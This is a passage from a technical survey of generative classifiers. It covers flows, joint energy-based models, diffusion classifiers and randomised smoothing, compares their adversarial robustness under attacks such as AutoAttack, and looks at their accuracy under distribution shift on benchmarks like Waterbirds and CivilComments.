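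Such a test can detect the house numbers, but not images whose likelihoods overlap with those of the training distribution. A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random foreign one. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) reports that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 has an AUROC of 0.05 for house numbers, 0.55 for CIFAR-100 and 0.57 for celebrity portraits. Reversing the test turns 0.05 into 0.95, but values near 0.5 suggest that the likelihood hardly separates the datasets.

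Complexity corrections compare the number of bits the model uses to encode an image with its size after ordinary compression, so that smooth images no longer score highly just because they are simple. Likelihood ratios subtract the log-likelihood under a second model, trained on degraded images, to try to cancel the effect of background statistics.

Likelihood ratios can fail when image brightness changes. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested several ratios with models of CIFAR-10, using images of house numbers at different brightness levels as the out-of-distribution data. One ratio had an AUROC of 0.91 at normal brightness and 0.30 when the images were dimmed to a fifth of that. Another, based on blurred images, did almost perfectly on the dimmed images, but its AUROC fell to 0.31 at 1.8 times normal brightness.

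### Information-bottleneck flows

The other response was to change how the model is trained. An information bottleneck is an objective that rewards a representation for containing information about the label and penalises other information about the image. A flow is invertible, so it cannot discard any information, but adding a little noise to the inputs makes the objective usable. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (2020) used this method to nearly match the accuracy of standard networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

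*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to ImageNet. Its loss has two terms. The first makes the codes of all images together follow a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, ignoring the images' labels. The second, a cross-entropy weighted by β, pulls each code towards the Gaussian of its own class.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Bits per dimension |
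|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (ordinary flow) | – | 2.59 |
| β = 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 |
| β = 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 |
| β = 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 |
| β = 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 |
| Cross-entropy only | 76.3% | 47.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – |

The most accurate flow comes within about a percentage point of a ResNet-50's accuracy, using twice the computation, but it models images very poorly. The intermediate versions have some advantages, including less overconfidence. When the ResNet-50 was at least 99.7% confident, it made 6.8 times as many errors as that confidence implies, compared with 3.9 times for the flow with β = 1.

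On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, every flow did worse than the ResNet-50, which had a mean corruption error of 78.2%, compared with 83.1% for the best flow. The flow with β = 2 could detect some corruptions with a typicality test. Its AUROC was 0.95 for Gaussian noise and 0.97 for fog, but only 0.31 for snow, which is worse than guessing.

The Carlini–Wagner attack needed roughly twice as large a perturbation to fool the flows as to fool the ResNet-50. Attacks that also targeted the detector needed still larger perturbations, and the detector still caught some of them. Mackowiak and colleagues did not present this as a competitive defence, and they used only a gradient attack. The factor of two may overstate the flows' robustness, because a gradient attack on Fetaya and colleagues' flows had missed nearly all the errors that the Boundary Attack found.

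### Joint energy-based models

Grathwohl and colleagues found a density model in the scores of an ordinary classifier. Since a shift of all the scores fₖ(x) does not affect the softmax, their joint energy-based model (JEM) can use it to represent the density:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z, and so p(x) = Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible pairs of image and label add up to one. Nobody can compute it, but it cancels in p(y|x), which is the usual softmax.

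Training minimises the cross-entropy and also raises log p(x) on real images. Raising log p(x) requires samples from the model, because the gradient raises the density at real images and lowers it at sampled ones. The algorithm draws each sample by starting from noise or an earlier sample and taking 20 gradient steps towards higher density, adding a little noise at each step. This search for images that the network scores too highly resembles the attack step in adversarial training.

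JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.8% for a standard network and 67.6% for a classifier based on Glow. It detected images from other datasets better than Glow did, with an AUROC of 0.67 for both house numbers and CIFAR-100. But the softmax confidence of a standard network, with no density model, scored 0.93 for house numbers and 0.85 for CIFAR-100.

Grathwohl and colleagues applied up to ten sampling steps to a suspicious image before classifying it. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) explains that such steps tend to move any input towards images that are more probable under the model, which might undo an attack. Grathwohl and colleagues attacked the whole procedure with PGD, averaging over its random choices, and reported robustness not far below that of adversarial training. They tested only 300 images because the attacks required so much computation.

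Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on the same models in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*.

| Sampling steps before classification | L∞ limit | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/255 | 50.8% | 42.6% |
| 10 | 4/255 | 72.6% | 48.0% |
| 0 | 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.9% |

At 8/255, almost all the robustness disappeared, and the benefit of the ten sampling steps shrank from 28 points to less than four. Mądry and colleagues' network keeps 44.0% accuracy under the same test. One of AutoAttack's gradient attacks alone reduced the energy-based model's accuracy to 11.7%, so the model's gradients were usable and the original attack had been too weak. Energy-based training does seem to help against very small perturbations, since the model keeps 42.6% accuracy at 4/255 without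 any sampling steps.

Grathwohl and colleagues had also started from noise and altered it to increase JEM's confidence that the image was a car. JEM's images showed recognisable parts of cars, while a standard network's were still shapeless noise despite its high confidence. ABS passed a similar test on digits. JEM's low robust accuracy shows that a model can pass this test and still misclassify real photographs after small changes.

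Training also regularly diverged, and the researchers had to restart it with other settings. *JEM++* (2021) proposed changes to improve accuracy, stability and speed. However, Sustek (2023), in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, still described the standard procedure as unstable and often needing restarts.

### Adversarially trained class densities

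*Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) combined class densities with adversarial training. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a separate network is trained to distinguish clean images of that class from adversarially perturbed images of the other nine. The "cat" network, for example, is trained on pictures of dogs altered to score highly as cats, which is the obvious attack. The output dₖ(x) is treated as the logarithm of an unnormalised density for class k, and the classifier picks the class with the highest dₖ(x) + cₖ. The constants cₖ stand in for the unknown normalising constants and had little effect in practice.

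This generative classifier had 88.1% clean accuracy and 72.3% robust accuracy at an L2 limit of 0.5. An adversarially trained softmax network of similar total capacity had 90.8% and 70.2%. The generative classifier's lead in robust accuracy grew with larger perturbations, although it had trained on smaller ones (0.3 instead of 0.5).

The two-point lead at the standard limit is less secure than the results for JEM under AutoAttack. Yin used a special attack that maximises the score of each wrong class in turn but does not try to lower the score of the right class, so a stronger attack may exist. He also used the test set to decide when to stop training. An earlier classifier of this type, which he helped design, was ten times larger than the softmax network it was compared with and much less robust once other researchers attacked it properly. Softmax networks can also match the new result.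 One in Croce and Hein's tests had 91.1% clean accuracy and kept 72.9% under AutoAttack.

It is also unclear how much of the robustness comes from modelling the inputs. Each network learns to separate one class from the others under attack, which is close to ordinary adversarial training. Unlike a flow, the network does not have to account for every pixel. The method needs one network per class, so Yin recommends it mainly for problems with few classes.

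## Diffusion models as classifiers under attack

Most of the likelihood models that failed on photographs also faced a trade-off between modelling images accurately and labelling them accurately. Diffusion models, which most current image generators use, can do both well, so they are a better test of whether modelling the inputs makes a classifier robust. One early diffusion classifier lost all its accuracy under attack, but a later one reportedly has slightly higher robust accuracy than the best adversarially trained networks.

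### Adding noise and predicting it

To train a diffusion model, the algorithm repeatedly takes an image x, draws an array ε of independent standard normal numbers, and mixes the two:

xₜ = √αₜ · x + σₜ · ε

The noise level t often runs from 1 to 1,000. At the lowest levels xₜ is almost the original image, and at the highest it is almost pure noise. A neural network takes xₜ, t and the class label y, and predicts the noise ε as ε̂(xₜ, t, y). The loss is the squared distance ‖ε̂ − ε‖².

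Suppose that √αₜ = 0.6 and σₜ = 0.8, and that a pixel with the value 0.5 receives the noise −1. Its noisy value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.5, and the network has to infer the noise from it. The surrounding pixels help, and so does the label, because it rules out many images that would otherwise fit the noisy pixels. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise it predicts.

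The prediction error also gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood log p(x|y). A diffusion model resembles a variational autoencoder with a fixed encoder, where the code for an image is the whole sequence of its noisy versions, so the argument that gives the ELBO for an autoencoder applies here too.

This bound consists mainly of one Kullback–Leibler divergence per noise level. Each divergence compares two distributions for the slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁ given xₜ, one computed with knowledge of the original x and the other from the network's prediction alone. Both are Gaussian with the same variance s², so their divergence is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2s². The means differ only because one uses the true noise and the other the predicted noise, so this distance is proportional to ‖ε̂ − ε‖. Combining the levels gives

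log p(x|y) ≥ −E[wₜ ‖ε̂(xₜ, t, y) − ε‖²] + C

where E averages over noise levels and random noise, the weights wₜ contain the factors of proportionality, and C is a small constant that diffusion classifiers ignore.

### From prediction errors to a label

A diffusion classifier uses the bound in place of the likelihood:

1. It adds random noise to the image at one noise level.
2. It runs the network once for each label and records the weighted squared error of each prediction.
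3. It repeats this at many noise levels and averages the errors for each label.
4. It chooses the label with the lowest average error.

If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns the average errors e into probabilities, p(y|x) = exp(−e_y) / Σₖ exp(−eₖ). For an image with an error of 25 under "cat" and 27 under "dog", the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88, and that of "dog" is 0.12. An attacker has to raise the "cat" error by just over 2 relative to the "dog" error to change the prediction to "dog".

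Random variation can easily hide such a small difference. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) therefore used the same noisy image for every label, which cancels much of the variation. Eight noise levels were then enough to maintain accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

They also found that accuracy depends heavily on the weights. With the weights from the likelihood bound, a standard diffusion model classified 44.5% of 512 CIFAR-10 images correctly. Equal weights gave 85.8%, and the weights used to train the model gave 94.9%. The bound's weights grow steeply as the noise gets weaker, which probably gives too much influence to nearly clean images, where the label hardly helps to predict the noise. So the diffusion classifiers that work well do not strictly compare likelihoods.

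### An accurate density model without robustness

Likelihoods can still classify photographs well if the model is trained for that purpose. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, trained a diffusion model to maximise likelihood and computed p(x|y) without the bound. Their network estimates the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy images. This is equivalent to predicting the noise, because the best noise prediction is −σₜ times the score.

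The score also defines a deterministic path from each image to a code made of noise. The path works like a normalising flow with infinitely many thin layers, so the density of the image is the density of its code, corrected for how much the path stretches space. The classifier follows one path per label and picks the label under which the image has the highest density.

The diffusion model classified 95.04% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, almost as many as a comparable discriminative network (95.42%), and needed only 3.11 bits per dimension. Fetaya and colleagues' most accurate flow reached 84.0% accuracy at 3.53 bits per dimension. The diffusion model also avoided a flaw they had found in flows, since it assigned blends of two photographs lower likelihoods than the originals, on average over 500 pairs.

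PGD still reduced the diffusion classifier's accuracy to 0.00%, both with perturbations of up to 8/255 in L∞ and with perturbations of up to 0.5 in L2. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only 216 images, because one gradient computation took about 90 minutes, but a larger sample could hardly change the conclusion. A better density model is not enough to restore the robustness seen on digits. The high likelihood of blended images also cannot be the only reason that robustness is lost.

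They suggested two other reasons. One is that Euclidean distance suits digits but not photographs, as Li, Bradshaw and Sharma had suspected. The other is that the digit models used short codes, whereas a diffusion model's code has as many entries as the image.

### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

Classifiers that average prediction errors over random noise have done much better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, attacked such a classifier directly with AutoAttack. It kept 35.9% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 77.0% under L2 attacks, at the same perturbation limits that reduced the score-based classifier's accuracy to zero. A plausible reason is that the noise masks much of a small perturbation, while the score-based path starts at the perturbed image.

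To improve on 35.9%, they added a step before classification called likelihood maximisation. It changes the image so that the diffusion model, run without a label, predicts the added noise more accurately. The step makes five updates, each using one random noise level. No colour value may move more than 8/255 from the input, because a larger change could move the image into another class. The complete system is called the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC).

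They also changed the last layer of the network to predict the noise for all ten labels in a single pass. Trained in the usual way, this shared network gave nearly identical predictions for every label and only 60% accuracy. Training it with the cross-entropy loss raised test accuracy to 82.5%, but its robust accuracy was 0%. They solved this by training it to reproduce the predictions of an ordinary diffusion model that takes the label as input.

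The network trained with cross-entropy had the same architecture and also averaged over noise, but it was not robust, so neither the architecture nor the averaging is enough for robustness. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning to remove noise forces the network to use robust features.

### What the optimal model shows

Chen and colleagues also derived the diffusion model with the lowest possible error on a finite set of examples. A classifier based on it gives class y the score

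−E[(αₜ/σₜ²) ‖Σᵢ sᵢ (x − xᵢ)‖²]

where the xᵢ are the examples of class y. The weights sᵢ add up to one and are largest for the examples closest to the noisy input. The classifier thus compares the input with a weighted average of similar real examples from each class. Under AutoAttack, it kept 100% accuracy.

However, the set of examples includes the test images as well as the training images. An L∞ perturbation of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74 in L2. If the nearest image of another class is at a distance of 6 from the original, the perturbed image is still at least 4.26 from every example of the wrong class. When the noise is weak, nearly all the weight falls on the nearest example of each class, so the relevant squared distances are at most 3.0 for the right class and at least 18.1 for the wrong one.

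The optimal classifier is robust because it has stored the correct label for every test image, so the theorem does not show that a model trained on other images would be robust. If the set contained only the training images, the classifier would be a soft version of the nearest-neighbour method, and Euclidean distance is a poor measure of whether different photographs have similar content.

### Results on CIFAR-10

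The table compares the diffusion classifiers with networks trained adversarially on extra images from a diffusion model. The evaluation used 512 CIFAR-10 test images for most of the classifiers. The last column is for StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

| Classifier | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on L∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
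| Adversarial training on L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

RDC is 4.8 points ahead of the best adversarially trained network under L∞, although it never trained on adversarial examples. But an accuracy measured on 512 images has a margin of error of nearly four points either way, so RDC's 75.67% is not clearly higher than the 73.71% of the best model on RobustBench, which was tested on the full test set.

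The advantage under unfamiliar attacks is more convincing for L2 than for StAdv. Under L2, RDC scored 12 points higher than the network trained on L∞ and almost as high as the one trained on L2. StAdv did not fool the plain diffusion classifier on any image and fooled RDC on about two. A failure this complete could mean that the attack is ill-suited to this kind of classifier. Chen and colleagues claim an average lead of more than 30 points across the three attacks, but without StAdv it is about 8.5.

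RDC also led on CIFAR-100, with 53.1% robust accuracy against 42.7% for adversarial training, in a test on 128 images.

### How strong were the attacks?

RDC is hard to attack because likelihood maximisation uses gradients to update the image. An exact attack has to differentiate those gradients, which takes so much memory that Chen and colleagues could do it only for a version with one update instead of five. They attacked the full version with the gradient substitution that Athalye and colleagues had used against thermometer encoding. For this attack, they ran all five updates in the forward pass but calculated the gradient as if the updates left the image unchanged.

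| Updates before classification | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact gradient | 69.53% |
| 1 | Substituted gradient | 69.92% |
| 5 | Substituted gradient | 75.67% |
| 5 | Substituted gradient, with a penalty on unlikely images | 77.54% |

With one update, the exact gradient fooled the classifier on only two more images than the substitute did. The researchers took this as evidence that the substitute is good enough. But the approximation may get worse with each update, because it ignores more of the computation. Exact gradients had made a large difference when they attacked DiffPure, a defence that denoises images before an ordinary network classifies them. The 69.53% for the one-update version is therefore better supported than the 75.67%.

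They also checked whether randomness was hiding the gradients. Gradients from repeated runs were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and about as large as those of adversarially trained networks. Averaging five or ten gradients per attack step did not lower robust accuracy on 64 images. Another adaptive attack, which tried to match the class scores of a clean image from a different class, failed, leaving accuracy at 90.04%, slightly higher than on clean images.

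A further experiment shows that randomness can make a defence look more robust than it is. Likelihood maximisation followed by an ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 71.7% when each update drew one noise level at random, but only 2.3% when each update averaged over all noise levels. The same change lowered the accuracy of a slower version of RDC, which runs the diffusion model separately for each label, only from 80.1% to 73.2%. Most of RDC's measured robustness therefore does not depend on this source of randomness.

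The closest precedent is JEM. A few sampling steps before classification also seemed to make it much more robust, but AutoAttack removed nearly all of that gain. The evidence for RDC is stronger because its evaluation already used AutoAttack's update rules and included exact gradients for one update.

### Randomised smoothing

A proof can settle what attacks leave open. Randomised smoothing turns any base classifier into one with a guarantee, by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifying each copy and taking a majority vote. If the winning label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label at most p_B, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

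R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. R is called the certified radius.

With two classes, the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is also the distance to a flat boundary in Ford and colleagues' calculation for noisy images. A flat boundary is the worst case for the majority vote, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape.

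If σ = 0.5 and the base classifier gives the right label to 90% of noisy copies, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. At 99% it is 1.16. Doubling the noise would double the radius if the percentages stayed the same, but the base classifier makes more mistakes on noisier images. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the certificate relies on an estimate from thousands of noisy copies and has a small chance of being wrong.

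Certified accuracy at radius R is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least R. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

### Certifying a diffusion classifier

A diffusion classifier already averages over noise, which suggests that it might have a robustness guarantee without any voting. Chen and colleagues derived one by showing that the classifier is Lipschitz, meaning that, for some constant L, a perturbation of length δ changes each class probability by at most Lδ. If the probabilities of the two most likely labels differ by g, the prediction cannot change while δ is below g/(2L).

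A neural network alone can have extremely steep gradients, so the proof uses the noise. If h is the network's output and ε is standard normal noise, then

∇ E[h(x + σε)] = E[h(x + σε) · ε] / σ

The right-hand side contains no derivative of h. The outputs are bounded because pixel values are bounded, so the slope of the average is bounded however steep the network is. The resulting constant hardly depends on the number of pixels.

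The guarantee is valid but covers only very small perturbations. The guaranteed radius cannot exceed about 0.39 even for a completely confident classifier, and with the usual weights it averaged 0.0002. Changing one colour value by one level out of 255 has an L2 norm of 0.0039, about twenty times that average. Giving zero weight to the lower noise levels raised the average to 0.156, but this may reduce actual robustness because the classifier then uses only very noisy images.

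Chen and colleagues therefore combined diffusion classifiers with randomised smoothing, which required a diffusion classifier that works on noisy images. Their best version first estimates the clean image from a noisy copy. It then adds more noise at a range of higher levels, denoises the result under each label, and chooses the label whose reconstructions are closest to the first estimate. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over 10,000 noisy copies of the image.

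The main alternative is to denoise each copy with a diffusion model and pass it to an ordinary classifier. One such method denoises in a single step, while DensePure denoises repeatedly with different random draws and takes a vote. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Base classifier | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One denoising step, then an ordinary classifier | 88.0% | 73.8% | 41.6% | 31.0% |
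| DensePure, then an ordinary classifier | 87.6% | 76.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Denoising, then a standard diffusion classifier | 87.5% | 68.8% | 41.2% | 25.6% |
| Diffusion classifier for noisy images | 91.2% | 82.2% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

(Clean accuracies are for the smaller radii. The settings used for a radius of 1.0 lower them by about 14 points.)

The diffusion classifier for noisy images does best in the table, even though its competitors in the first two rows used extra training data and ten times as many noisy copies. But the table omits *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which uses an ordinary classifier trained to handle noise. The method adds a small amount of new noise to each denoised copy several times and averages the classifier's predictions. *DiffSmooth* reports 43.6% at a radius of 1.0, better than the diffusion classifier's 38.2%, but only 59.2% at a radius of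 0.5, where the diffusion classifier reaches 70.7%.

The 70.7% is the most secure result for a diffusion classifier because, apart from the small statistical risk, no future attack within an L2 distance of 0.5 can lower it. It does not confirm RDC's 75.67%, which is for a different classifier and a different threat model, whose L∞ limit of 8/255 allows L2 changes well above 0.5.

### Cost and results on ImageNet

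Diffusion classifiers need many network evaluations for each image. Chen and colleagues timed several methods on CIFAR-10, using one Nvidia 3090 graphics card.

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 0.01 |
| RDC, one pass for all labels | 1.43 |
| RDC, one pass per label | 9.86 |
| Score-based classifier | 15.78 |

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* also reports that using fewer noise levels to reduce computation hardly affected clean accuracy but significantly reduced robust accuracy. *ADBM* (2024), which presents a competing denoising defence, estimates that RDC requires several hundred times as much computation as its own method.

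Chen and colleagues also tested RDC on larger images, using 256 from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine. Against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, RDC had 58.4% robust accuracy, compared with 56.6% for the best adversarially trained network. That 1.8-point lead is well within the margin of error for so few images, and choosing among nine classes is much easier than choosing among a thousand.

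The certified classifier did face all thousand classes, but on pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Base classifier on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure, then an ordinary classifier | 35.4% | 29.3% | 18.6% |
| Diffusion classifier for noisy images | 46.3% | 38.3% | 32.8% |

Part of its lead at small radii comes from its higher accuracy on clean images, 54.4% against 37.7%. To make the test feasible, Chen and colleagues compared all the classes at a few noise levels, discarded those with much larger errors than the best, and evaluated only the rest thoroughly. Certifying one image still took about 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours, on one graphics card, and DensePure took about three times as long. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues needed 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture once each and 11 seconds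 to classify them.

### Later evaluations

*Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) tested a diffusion classifier for facial expressions against Square Attack, Pixle (which rearranges pixels) and one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD. It reports that three leading discriminative networks were highly vulnerable to all three attacks. But all the models were trained only on clean images, so the results do not show how the diffusion classifier would compare with adversarially trained networks.

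A related system proved much less robust than reported when other researchers tested it. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) describes small classifiers trained on the internal activations of a frozen diffusion model. They add random noise to each input but do not compare prediction errors under different labels. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) attacked one configuration with expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over the random noise. Its robust accuracy fell from a reported 46.0% to 17.3%.

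Huang and colleagues did not re-test RDC, and they cite its robustness as an advantage of diffusion classifiers. Their result is still a reason to be cautious about defences that rely on noise at test time. RDC uses both randomness and optimisation while classifying, and RobustBench excludes defences that use either because adaptive attacks have often broken them.

They also trained a linear classifier on diffusion activations, keeping the noise fixed so that randomness could not hide the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier resisted very small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but needed adversarial training to be competitive at larger ones.

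## Generative classifiers under distribution shift

A classifier that resists adversarial examples can still fail on slides from a hospital absent from its training data, so diffusion classifiers also need testing on data unlike their training set. Li, Kumar and Pathak ran such a test on five standard benchmarks. They trained diffusion models on images and language models on text, turned each into a classifier with Bayes' rule, and compared these classifiers with networks trained to predict labels.

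### Why modelling the whole input might help

An ordinary network can fit most training examples with a shortcut, and examples it already classifies confidently provide almost no gradient for learning anything else. A class-conditional generative model still gets a gradient from such examples because its loss, −log p(x|y), depends on how well it predicts the whole image. If it has learned that waterbirds usually have water behind them, it predicts the background better but still predicts the bird's pixels badly. Training therefore keeps improving its description of the bird, both in typical pictures and in those without water.

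A model that has learned both features need not rely on them equally. The text version of the classifier is a good illustration of how Bayes' rule weighs them. An autoregressive language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Li, Kumar and Pathak put a token for the class at the start of every text and trained the model to predict the rest, so that

log p(x|y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | y, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

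They classify a text by running the model once with each class token and choosing the class under which the text is most probable. Each token in the text changes the log-odds by the log of the ratio of its probabilities under the two classes. Suppose an insult at some point in a comment is 20 times as probable if the comment is toxic, while the name of a religious group is twice as probable. The insult adds 3.0 to the log-odds of "toxic", and the group's name adds only 0.7. Kasa and colleagues trace the idea of putting the label first to a 2017 study by Yogatama and colleagues, who used recurrent networks.

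### Results on five benchmarks

The table compares ordinary training with the generative classifiers. "Shifted" means accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets. For FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, this is accuracy for the worst region in later years.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, ID | Generative, ID | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
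| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

Under distribution shift, the generative classifiers also beat all the remedies for discriminative networks that Li, Kumar and Pathak tried, but not always by much. On CelebA, a discriminative network trained with balanced classes came within half a point of the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy and had higher in-distribution accuracy (94.1%). On CivilComments, the generative classifier was three points more accurate than the class-balanced network in the worst group but ten points less accurate in distribution.

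In plots of shifted accuracy against ID accuracy for Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers lie on the same trend line as the discriminative networks, so they do better on shifted data roughly as their higher ID accuracy predicts. On CelebA and CivilComments they lie above the line, which means they have effective robustness, or higher shifted accuracy than their ID accuracy predicts. The Camelyon17 results are too noisy to tell. The generative classifiers also showed effective robustness on two further datasets with unfamiliar subgroups, Living-17 and Entity-30, with a much stronger effect on Entity-30.

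Li, Kumar and Pathak call this the first algorithmic approach to show effective robustness. That seems too strong, since Taori and colleagues had already measured 22.7 points of it for an adversarially trained network on ImageNet-R. The image results also come from checkpoints of a single training run per dataset. This matters most for Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues found that similar networks can perform very differently at the new hospital.

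### Tests of the explanation

Li, Kumar and Pathak tested whether the learning signal lasts by measuring the size of the gradient from each training example on CivilComments, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative network, the gradients from majority examples quickly vanished, while those from minority examples started high but eventually decayed too. In the generative classifier, both groups had similar gradients, which grew slightly during training.

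Another experiment suggests that a lasting gradient is not enough. It moved the class token from the start of the text to the end, so that the same kind of model learned p(x) and then p(y|x). If generative training simply taught better features, this version should also have improved, but it did not.

| Training objective on CivilComments | ID accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
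| p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The middle version also had a lasting gradient, because predicting the text always leaves something to improve, but its worst-group accuracy did not rise. This is probably because its last step can still use a shortcut to predict the label, however much the model has learned about the text. When the class token comes first, the model can choose a label only by comparing how well each class predicts the words.

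The low ID accuracy of the last version fits Fetaya and colleagues' finding that maximum likelihood gives the label very little weight.

Model size does not explain the results either. The diffusion models had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50, but enlarging the discriminative network to a ResNet-152 did not help on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On FMoW, only the step from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 helped. The three text models in the table had identical architectures and sizes. Larger generative classifiers did better on FMoW and CivilComments, but on Camelyon17 a model 5.5 times as large was less accurate at the new hospital.

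A generative classifier does not need to produce good images, because only the comparison between classes matters. On CelebA, one reached 90% accuracy, averaged over the classes, while its generated portraits still had obvious flaws. However, accuracy rose as the model's loss on new images fell, and dropped when the model began to overfit.

### A case with an exact answer

Li, Kumar and Pathak also studied an artificial problem simple enough to solve by hand. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ. The spurious feature equals y in 90% of cases and −y in the other 10%, the minority. Each input also has about a thousand entries of pure noise.

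Their generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a multidimensional bell curve to each class, with the same covariance for both. With unlimited data the noise entries get zero weight. Since the two remaining features are independent within each class, the weight of each is the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class:

- The core feature has means of +1 and −1 and variance σ², so its weight is 2/σ².
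- The spurious feature has means of +0.8 and −0.8, because 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36 = 4.4.

In a minority case with y = +1, the spurious feature is −1. With σ = 0.15, the core weight is 88.9 and the score is 88.9 × core − 4.4. LDA makes a mistake only if the core feature falls below 0.05, which almost never happens because that is more than six standard deviations below its mean. With σ = 0.6, the core weight is only 5.6, so the core feature has to exceed 0.8 to outweigh the spurious feature. It fails to do so in 37% of minority cases, whereas a classifier that used the core feature alone would be wrong in 4.8%.

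LDA therefore relies most on whichever feature varies least within a class relative to the distance between the classes, even if that feature is a shortcut. This helps only when the core feature is the more consistent one.

Logistic regression, the discriminative counterpart, learns the true log-odds if it has unlimited data, and these give the spurious feature a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2.

| Core deviation σ | Core weight, both methods | Spurious weight, LDA | Spurious weight, logistic regression | Minority errors, LDA | Minority errors, logistic regression |
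|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 88.9 | 4.4 | 2.2 | almost none | almost none |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 37% | 16% |

So with unlimited data, logistic regression relies on the shortcut less than LDA. LDA gives the shortcut too much weight because it treats a two-valued feature as if it were normally distributed. Any advantage of LDA in this problem must come from how the two methods behave with limited data.

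In the experiments with σ = 0.15, logistic regression put considerable weight on the spurious feature until it had thousands of training examples, while LDA put almost none on it with as few as 16. With few examples and many noise entries, logistic regression can classify the majority by the shortcut and use the noise to memorise the exceptions. The two methods had similar ID accuracy, but only logistic regression had a large accuracy gap between majority and minority. When σ was 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both.

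### Why neither approach always wins

To find out which conditions favour each method, Li, Kumar and Pathak trained both on 32 examples while varying the amount of noise and the size B of the spurious feature, which now takes the values +B and −B. They drew a map of the results, which they call a phase diagram, for each of several values of σ. The maps contain three main regions:

- With little noise, logistic regression is better on both ID data and the minority.
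- With a lot of noise, it overfits, and LDA is usually better on both.
- In between, if the shortcut is strong enough, logistic regression is better on ID data and LDA on the minority.

A larger spurious feature favours LDA over logistic regression because scaling the feature doesn't change its effect on LDA's score. In the formula for LDA's weights, multiplying the feature by B multiplies the difference between its class means by B and its variance by B². Its weight is therefore 4.4/B, and its contribution to the score, the weight times ±B, is still 4.4 in size. Logistic regression on a small training set converges to the boundary with the widest margin around the training examples, and a feature with large values needs only a small weight to widen that margin. As σ grows, LDA depends more on the spurious feature and the noise, and loses its advantage.

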